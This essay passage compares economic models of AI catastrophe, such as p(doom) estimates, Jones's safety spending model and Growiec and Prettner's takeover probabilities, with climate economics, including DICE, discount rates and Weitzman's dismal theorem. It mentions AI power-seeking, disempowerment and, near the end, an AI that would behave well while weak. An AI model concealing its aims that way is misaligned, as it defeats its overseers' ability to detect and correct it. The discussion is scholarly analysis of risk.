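Thinking about AI has also led Growiec to propose a change to standard economic models, which divide the sources of output into capital and labour. He divides them into hardware, which performs physical actions, and software, which supplies the information that guides those actions. People and machines can each contribute to both. This makes it easy to describe an economy in which machines do all the thinking, because digital software can replace human minds without changing the basic equation. Schwinger's borrowing from the engineers reached the centre of physics within a few years, but by Growiec's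 own account the economics of transformative AI is still a niche topic.

### One number with several meanings

"P(doom)" began as slang for a person's probability of an AI catastrophe, and now appears in the title of an economics journal article. It fits Star and Griesemer's definition of a boundary object. People on forums use it to show roughly where they stand. Economists can compare it with the largest risk a planner would accept, and philosophers can calculate it by multiplying credences. The referees who rejected Growiec and Prettner's paper considered it an estimate without evidence.

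The meaning of p(doom) shifts even within Growiec and Prettner's paper. They first explain that it typically refers to human extinction within this century, but their formula for it also covers permanent disempowerment. They also report Toby Ord's estimate of one in six as a probability of extinction, although Ord was estimating the risk of existential catastrophe, which includes disasters that leave survivors.

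These differences can be large. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that transformative AI will arrive this century, a 10% chance that it will arrive and kill everyone, and a 15% chance that it will arrive and leave people alive but permanently powerless. Their p(doom) is 10% if the term means extinction, and 25% if it also covers disempowerment. It is about 42% if the term means the chance of either outcome given that transformative AI arrives this century.

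Growiec and Prettner compare published values of p(doom), which range from less than 0.01% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun to more than 95% for Yudkowsky. Their figure of 0.38% for superforecasters matches the median from the 2022 tournament, which defined extinction precisely. Heads of AI companies gave their figures in interviews, where p(doom) has no such fixed definition, so two people with different values may not disagree. By contrast, when the mathematicians and string theorists got different numbers, they knew that at least one group had made a mistake, because both were counting the same curves.

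Grinnell's museum avoided this problem by making every collector follow the same rules. The closest equivalents for AI risk are the tournament, which had a fixed threshold and deadline, and the form Open Philanthropy used to ask each reviewer for probabilities on the same six premises.

Growiec and Prettner write that, to their knowledge, nobody has asked experts for the separate probabilities in their formula. Carlsmith's reviewers and 21 superforecasters had answered closely related questions years earlier. Those questions don't match the formula's steps exactly, but the answers would have been a better starting point than invented values. Here, economists and philosophers worked on the same argument without using each other's results.

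Results can lose their qualifications when researchers in another discipline cite them. Growiec and Prettner cite Turner and Tarsney to support the claim that transformative AI will seek power and resources. But Turner and colleagues say their theorems don't prove this, and Tarsney doesn't argue that real systems will have anything like random goals.

In Galison's view, this kind of simplification makes trade possible, because an experimenter can use a theorist's rules without knowing every proof behind them. But an experimenter who misapplies the rules may get a prediction that the detector data contradict. An economist who applies a theorem about random goals to AI systems whose goals are not random gets no such warning, because the model produces a result either way.

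### Who pays

Donors who worry about AI have paid for much of the philosophical exchange. Open Philanthropy funded Carlsmith's report and its reviews, and has given money to the Global Priorities Institute and the Center for AI Safety.

The museum in Berkeley also had a patron, and a patron can decide what people study and who studies it without deciding what they find. Annie Alexander, an amateur naturalist and heir to a shipping and sugar fortune, founded the museum in 1908, chose Grinnell as its director and contributed more than 20,000 specimens. Grinnell did research there that biologists still use.

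There is some evidence that this has been true of AI risk. Thorstad developed his criticism of the singularity hypothesis while the Global Priorities Institute was paying him. Open Philanthropy published his estimate of the risk in the same table as Carlsmith's, although Thorstad's was about 250,000 times smaller.

Still, donors can influence a debate without rejecting anyone's conclusions. A philosopher who considers the subject a waste of time is unlikely to apply for a fellowship in it, so the critics donors support are mostly people who think the question deserves careful study. The Global Priorities Institute's agenda listed seven kinds of work on catastrophic risk. One was explicitly for arguments against the danger, another was on whether reducing it should be a priority, and most of the rest were on how to understand, detect or prevent it.

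By Collins, Evans and Gorman's standard, this cooperation is voluntary, because nobody forces a philosopher to take the money. But a tenured professor loses little by turning down a fellowship, while someone moving between short contracts may choose the subject because that is where the jobs are.

Growiec and Prettner depended less on donors worried about AI catastrophe. Poland's National Science Centre, a public agency, funded their project, "Will Artificial General Intelligence Bring Extinction or Cornucopia?" The pressure on them came more from journals, since a paper that made a small change to a standard model and left out the takeover would have been easier to publish.

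## How economics took in climate risk

Economists had already taken up one danger described by natural scientists, climate change, by adding it to a standard growth model. In the mid-1970s William Nordhaus, a Yale economist on sabbatical in Vienna, shared an office with an environmental researcher. According to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Economists have workable policy ideas for addressing climate change*, this helped spark his interest in the subject, and while in Vienna he came up with the target of limiting global warming to 2°C. He later won a Nobel prize for a model in which the best policy allows warming well above 2°C.

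In his Nobel lecture, published as *Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2019) recalled puzzling over the first printout of an early model in 1975. It listed the best path for emissions and how much one extra ton would cost society. By 1977 he had realised that governments could charge polluters this amount as a carbon tax.

### From a tonne of carbon to a tax

The Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy, or DICE, followed in 1992. In the standard growth model, people give up some consumption today to build machines that let them consume more later. DICE treats cutting emissions as another such investment.

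*Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus 2023) sets out a recent version. Workers and machines produce output, and in 2020 every $1,000 of output released about 0.29 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Land use and other gases add to the warming. Oceans and forests absorb part of the carbon dioxide, but a smaller share the more people emit. Each doubling of the amount in the air eventually warms the planet by 3°C. If countries keep their current policies, the air will hold about twice as much carbon dioxide in 2100 as in 2020, and the world will be 3.8°C warmer than in 1765.

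The next step turns degrees into money. A damage function is the formula that converts warming into lost output, and the one in DICE is

$$D=0.003467\times T^2,$$

where $D$ is the share of world output lost each year and $T$ is the warming in degrees. At 3°C the loss is $0.003467\times9$, or 3.12%. At 6°C it is 12.5%. Because the formula squares the temperature, an extra tenth of a degree costs 0.07% of output in a world that has warmed by 1°C, and 0.21% in one that has warmed by 3°C.

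Preventing the damage costs money too. In 2020, halving emissions would have cost about 1.8% of output and ending them about 11%. The second half costs more because people make the cheapest cuts first. The planner in DICE keeps cutting until avoiding one more tonne would cost as much as the harm that tonne would do. Economists call that harm, added up over all later years and discounted to the present, the social cost of carbon. For a tonne emitted in 2020, it came to $53. A tax at that level gives every firm a reason to make only the cuts that cost less than the harm they prevent.

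In Nordhaus's Nobel lecture, the optimal policy let warming pass 3°C by 2100, and *Climate economics support for the UN climate targets* puts his figure at 3.5°C. The 2023 version of his model gives 2.7°C, after Barrage and Nordhaus raised their estimate of the damage at 3°C of warming from about 2% of output to 3.1% and slightly lowered the discount rate. *Climate economics support for the UN climate targets* finds that the UN's stricter targets may be optimal, given updated physics, updated damages and a range of expert views on ethics.

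Barrage and Nordhaus value all consumption, present and future, at $6,266 trillion under current policies. Their best policy adds $107 trillion, and a strict 2°C limit adds $83 trillion. Choosing the 2°C limit over the best policy therefore costs $24 trillion, or 0.4% of the total. Anyone who worries about dangers that the damage function leaves out could reasonably think the limit is worth that cost.

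### What a century is worth

Nordhaus's best-known opponent was Nicholas Stern, who led a review of climate economics for the British government in 2006 and wanted much faster cuts in emissions. They differed mainly over the discount rate. Stern treated the rate as an ethical question and thought people should not count for less because they are born later. By Nordhaus's account, this approach gives a rate of around 1% a year. Nordhaus preferred a market rate of around 5%, the return people can get on other investments. Damage a century from now counts almost fifty times as much at 1% as at 5%.

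Nordhaus argued that spending on the climate should be weighed against other uses of the money. A million dollars invested at 5% becomes $131 million in a century. If spending it on cutting emissions would prevent only $50 million of damage to our descendants, they would be better off with the investment. But this holds only if someone makes the investment, leaves it alone for a hundred years and pays the proceeds to the people whom warming harms. Nobody has set up such a fund, and a farmer in Bangladesh whose land floods will have no claim on the returns of an American pension. Stern's position also has a difficulty, since a government that really discounted at 1% should be saving far more for the future in every other way.

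Barrage and Nordhaus ran their model at several constant rates:

| Discount rate | Social cost of a tonne emitted in 2020 | Warming in 2100 under the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $429 | 1.85°C |
| 2% | $170 | 2.22°C |
| 3% | $87 | 2.62°C |
| 4% | $51 | 2.88°C |
| 5% | $33 | 3.03°C |

Every row uses the same physics and damage function, so only the discount rate determines whether the planner keeps warming to 2°C or lets it pass 3°C. In *Reflections on the 2018 Nobel Memorial Prize*, the philosopher Kelleher (2019) ranks Nordhaus's discount rates among the highest in climate economics and considers them a key reason Nordhaus always called the 2°C limit suboptimal.

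Stern accepted one reason for giving later welfare less weight, that humanity might not be there to enjoy it. He allowed 0.1% a year for this, which implies an almost 10% chance of extinction within a century. The figure plays the same role as the extinction hazard in the interest-rate rule that Chow and colleagues applied to AI. Stern used it as a small correction to the discount rate and did not model what might cause extinction.

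### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist, thought that the small chance of a climate disaster could matter more than discounting. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman 2009) starts from 22 published studies of how much the planet would warm if carbon dioxide doubled. Taken together, the studies gave roughly a 5% chance of more than 7°C of warming and a 1% chance of more than 10°C.

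Those studies left out the carbon dioxide and methane that thawing permafrost and other soils would release. A standard formula shows why that matters:

$$S=\frac{1.2}{1-f}.$$

Here $S$ is the warming from a doubling, 1.2°C is what it would be with no feedback, and $f$ measures how strongly warming causes further warming. A warming of 10°C corresponds to an $f$ of 0.88. Adding only 0.067 for the thawing soils raises $f$ to 0.947 and the warming to 22.6°C. Weitzman roughly estimated a 5% chance of more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C within about two centuries, if countries tightened their policies only gradually. In 2021 the UN's climate panel narrowed the range, judging that a doubling would very likely bring between 2°C and 5°C, which implies that Weitzman's extremes are much less likely than he estimated.

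Weitzman's theorem doesn't depend on those numbers. A distribution has a fat tail if the probability of extreme outcomes falls only slowly as they get more extreme. Weitzman showed that limited experience tends to produce fat tails. Even if the true distribution is thin-tailed, people have to estimate its width from past data, and it may be wider than they think. The data contain too few disasters to rule this out.

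Fat tails can make expected utility infinitely negative under the economist's usual utility formula. When the risk aversion coefficient is 2, utility is $-1/c$, so it becomes twice as negative each time consumption halves. Suppose there is a 1-in-10 chance that consumption falls to half of today's level, a 1-in-20 chance that it falls to a quarter, a 1-in-40 chance that it falls to an eighth, and so on without end. Each outcome contributes $-0.2$ to expected utility, and there are infinitely many outcomes, so the total is minus infinity. If the chances fell by a factor of four at each step, the contributions would be $-0.2$, $-0.1$, $-0.05$ and so on, adding up to only $-0.4$.

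Weitzman's result, which became known as the dismal theorem, is that an extra dollar for people in such a future also has infinite value. This implies that people today should give up almost anything to leave them slightly more, and cost-benefit analysis no longer gives a usable answer. Weitzman avoided this by limiting how bad the worst outcome can be, using something like the value of a statistical life, but for the end of civilisation. The answer then depends heavily on a figure that he could describe only as "presumably very big". His references include a 2007 article on the value of life by Robert Hall and Charles Jones, and Jones later modelled extinction by AI.

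In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, Nordhaus (2009) agreed that the choice of distribution matters but found that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. One condition is that utility falls without limit as consumption, $c$, approaches zero. With utility of $-1/c$, this implies that someone close enough to starvation is worse off than a dead person by an arbitrarily large amount, which is hard to believe. People also take small risks of death every day for modest gains, so they evidently don't regard death as infinitely bad.

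A floor on consumption makes the expected loss finite, but it can still be large. If the example above stops after ten halvings, at about a thousandth of today's consumption, the expected loss is 2.0, five times the loss in the thin-tailed case. In 2019 Nordhaus wrote that there was "no serious evidence" of fat tails in climate damages. That doesn't answer Weitzman's earlier argument that experience of mild warming can't settle the matter either way. Weitzman (2011) said he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular mathematics.

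### Where the damage figures come from

In *Climate Change Policy* (2013), the economist Robert Pindyck attacked the models as a whole, calling them "close to useless" for analysing policy. He objected that modellers choose the discount rate arbitrarily, that their damage functions have no basis in theory or evidence, and that the models provide no information about the chance of a catastrophe, which he thought mattered most. In a later book, quoted in a review from the Independent Institute, he described damage functions as "just arbitrary functions".

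Pindyck's charge is too strong for moderate warming, where there is some evidence, and about right for catastrophic warming. DICE gives a loss of 3.12% at 3°C. Published studies account for 1.62 points of this, and one study of tipping points (thresholds beyond which a change such as the melting of an ice sheet becomes sudden or hard to reverse) adds another 1 point. Barrage and Nordhaus added the remaining 0.5 by their own judgement. How steeply damage rises with temperature is also a choice. If damage rose with the fourth power of temperature and still came to 3.12% at 3°C, it would be 50% at 6°C, four times the loss that DICE gives. Barrage and Nordhaus themselves put a "warning label" on using the formula for large temperature increases.

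Estimates of the damage have mostly risen, but they have also spread further apart. The 1992 version of DICE, rerun with current policies, gives a social cost of carbon of $18 a tonne, compared with $61 in the 2023 version. Barrage and Nordhaus also tried a more pessimistic reading of the literature, in which 3°C of warming reduces output by 9%. This raised the social cost of carbon under the optimal policy from $53 to $132 a tonne, and lowered warming in 2100 under that policy to 1.9°C.

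Bilal and Känzig (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, estimate far larger losses from warming. Earlier studies had mostly compared temperatures and output country by country. Bilal and Känzig used natural swings in global temperature, which track extreme weather much more closely than national temperatures do. They found that 1°C of warming lowers world GDP by over 20% in the long run, whereas in DICE, warming from 1.25°C (the 2020 level) to 2.25°C lowers it by about 1.2%. They put the social cost of carbon at more than $1,200 a tonne.

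Bilal told the Harvard Gazette (2024) that, on the estimates at the time, another 2°C of warming by 2100 would halve output compared with a world that stopped warming, though people might still be richer than they are today. An earlier draft of *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* estimated a 12% loss of output for each degree and a social cost of carbon of $1,367 a tonne. The estimated loss later rose by more than half, while the social cost of carbon fell. There is also only one global temperature record, and its natural swings are small, so using them to predict the effects of several degrees of permanent warming takes a lot of extrapolation.

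In April 2024, Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research predicted in *Nature* that climate change would cost $38 trillion a year by 2049. The estimate was widely publicised, but they retracted the article in December 2025 after criticism of its data and methods. They told Retraction Watch that they broadly agreed with the criticisms (*Authors retract Nature paper projecting high costs of climate change*, 2025). *Nature* considered the changes too extensive for a correction, so the team will submit a new version for review, according to the institute's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025).

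By then a network of central banks and financial supervisors had used the estimate to update its climate scenarios. EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* describes the damage to the field's credibility but argues that a dispute over the true figure doesn't remove the threat. The critics could find the faults because they could examine the economic data behind the estimate.

### A price that agencies could use

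Despite these faults, the social cost of carbon gave officials a number they could use without forming their own opinion on ice sheets or Stern's ethical assumptions. Suppose a regulation would cost $10 billion and prevent 100 million tonnes of emissions. At $53 a tonne, the benefit is $5.3 billion and the regulation fails a cost-benefit test, but at $190 a tonne, the benefit is $19 billion and it passes.

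US agencies have used such estimates since 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases*. The Biden administration used a value of $190. The journalist Lisa Friedman reported that it relied on the method to tighten limits on emissions from cars, power plants, factories and refineries.

The Trump administration has all but ended federal agencies' practice of putting a money value on climate damage. In a May 2025 memo, Jeffrey Clark, the acting head of the White House's regulatory office, told agencies to stop unless a statute plainly required it, and said such cases would be "few to none" (quoted in Argus Media, *White House ends use of carbon cost*, 2025). The order also revoked the $190 figure for the social cost of carbon (Chemnick, *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*, 2025).

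Clark's memo (2025), *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, repeated Trump's view that the calculation of the social cost of carbon has "a poor basis in empirical science". Pindyck had made much the same complaint, but he wanted a simpler and more transparent way to design climate policy, whereas an agency that leaves climate damage out of its analysis in effect prices a tonne of carbon dioxide at zero.

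The US Environmental Protection Agency has also dropped the value of a statistical life. New York Law Journal (2026) reports that the agency had used a figure of about $11.7 million for 30 years but abandoned it in January 2026 without replacing it. Jones's calculations about AI still work because they depend on what people pay for safety, not on the agency's figure. But the government is unlikely to put a value on lives when it regulates AI if it won't do so for air pollution.

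Researchers outside the government have continued to estimate the harm from emissions. After the administration repealed emission limits for fossil-fuel power plants in September 2026 (Kovac, *Trump repeals emissions regulations of fossil-fuel power plants*), Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimated that this repeal and the repeal of standards for cars would together cause about $780 billion in harm from dirtier air, in addition to the lost climate benefits.

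Even governments that accepted the calculation seldom charged the carbon price it implied. Nordhaus reported in 2019 that the average carbon price worldwide was at most a tenth of the $36 he estimated with his model. He blamed free-riding, since a country that spends $100 on cutting emissions and prevents $200 of damage worldwide may receive only $20 of that benefit.

### What had no formula

The studies behind the 1.62% figure in DICE generally leave out lost species, ocean acidification, extreme events and social unrest, as Barrage and Nordhaus acknowledge. Any harm a study omits counts as zero in its total unless a modeller later adds an adjustment. Nordhaus rejects the claim that DICE ignored catastrophes, because the 2016 version already included a correction for unlikely disasters. But that correction and all the other damages together came to 2% of output at 3°C.

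The structure of DICE also rules out the worst outcomes. Warming takes a percentage off each year's output, and growth continues. Under current policies, Barrage and Nordhaus expect world output to rise from $118 trillion in 2015 to $774 trillion in 2100. A 5% loss would still leave the economy more than six times its 2015 size. The model's population approaches 10.8 billion however hot it gets, even at about 17°C of warming, where the damage formula reaches 100% of output. Deaths can enter the model only as a monetary value included in the percentage loss.

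Nordhaus conceded that people have firmer moral grounds for objecting when economists price ill health or the drowning of an island culture, but argued that including a rough value is better than omitting the harm. This is a good defence of rough values, but it doesn't cover harms that nobody has thought to value.

### Set beside the models of AI

Cowen had named climate change as a subject with models that people can examine and test. Nordhaus's model has tested well on the physics. In 1992 it projected 399 parts per million of carbon dioxide and 1.17°C of warming for 2015, and the 2023 version puts that year at 402 parts per million and 1.15°C. Its economic projections were much less accurate. The 1992 model projected only about a third of the world output now recorded for 2015, partly because it converted currencies differently. Barrage and Nordhaus call the history of these output projections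 "a complete disaster".

Economic models of AI catastrophe have no equivalent of the physics in climate models. DICE links tonnes of emissions to degrees of warming, but no established equation links computing power to the chance that an AI escapes human control. Economists can also estimate climate damage by comparing hot years with cool ones, but they have no record of small AI takeovers from which to estimate the damage AI might do. Jones therefore takes the probability of extinction as given, and Growiec and Prettner multiply four illustrative probabilities.

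In Jones's model of safety spending, the counterpart to the damage function is the curve along which risk falls as people spend more. Pindyck called Nordhaus's formula "arbitrary", and the word fits Jones's curve at least as well. In *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, Pindyck (2017) also rejected the popular remedy of giving each unknown quantity a range and running the model many times with random draws. He thought this "would buy us nothing". Jones used this method, and his average partly reflects the ranges he chose, which put the starting risk at no more than 2%. Weitzman had warned against trusting a simulation of an open-ended danger unless it goes very deep into the tail of the distribution.

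Economic models of AI risk handle catastrophe better than the climate models do. DICE has no variable for human survival, and Weitzman put a value on extinction only to keep his model from producing an infinite result. Jones makes survival the main thing at stake and treats extinction as a large but finite loss.

By Jones's figures, the rest of a person's life is worth about 180 years of consumption, so a 1% chance of extinction is equivalent to each person losing 1.8 years of consumption. Under the damage function in DICE, people would lose that much over about 58 years at 3°C of warming, before any discounting. An economist who accepts both figures should consider even a small risk of extinction roughly comparable to the main climate problem.

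The discount rate also matters less than it does for climate change if the planner counts only people alive today and the danger is near. Harm ten years away counts about one and a half times as much at a 1% discount rate as at 5%, so Jones's case for spending on safety avoids most of the dispute between Stern and Nordhaus.

### Where the comparison misleads

The comparison with climate economics can make the AI models look better supported than they are. Economists took up climate change after natural scientists had explained why carbon dioxide warms the planet, so they could argue about the size of the harm without having to establish its cause. With AI, people dispute the cause itself. A well-founded estimate of how bad extinction would be gives no reason to believe that an AI will seek power or that people will fail to stop it.

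The comparison with climate can also be unfair to arguments for AI catastrophe. Cowen wanted a model of AI catastrophe, but climate economists have no agreed model of climate catastrophe either. Weitzman's 5% came from extrapolating a set of studies far beyond any climate that people have observed. Someone who dismisses extinction by AI because nobody has calibrated a model of it should, by the same standard, dismiss the worst climate outcomes, which few economists would do.

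One tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm as any other, whoever emits it, so a single tax rate works for all emissions. AI systems differ in how much harm they could do. If one system in a thousand were dangerous, a tax equal to the average expected harm would be far too high for the 999 safe systems and far too low for the dangerous one. Tests, licences or bans may suit that kind of danger better than a tax.

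Carbon dioxide also behaves the same whether or not anyone is measuring it. Warming arrives gradually, so economists can revise their damage functions as it does. They could not learn this way from the AI Bostrom feared, because it would behave well while it was weak.

Finally, people can replace fossil fuels without giving up energy. Barrage and Nordhaus expect the cost of ending emissions to fall from 11% of output in 2020 to 2.7% in 2100. Nobody has a similar estimate of the cost of making AI safe and equally useful, or knows whether people can build it in time. If people could avoid the danger only by doing without advanced AI, they would also give up the longer lives for which Jones's planner accepted an extinction risk of more than 25%.
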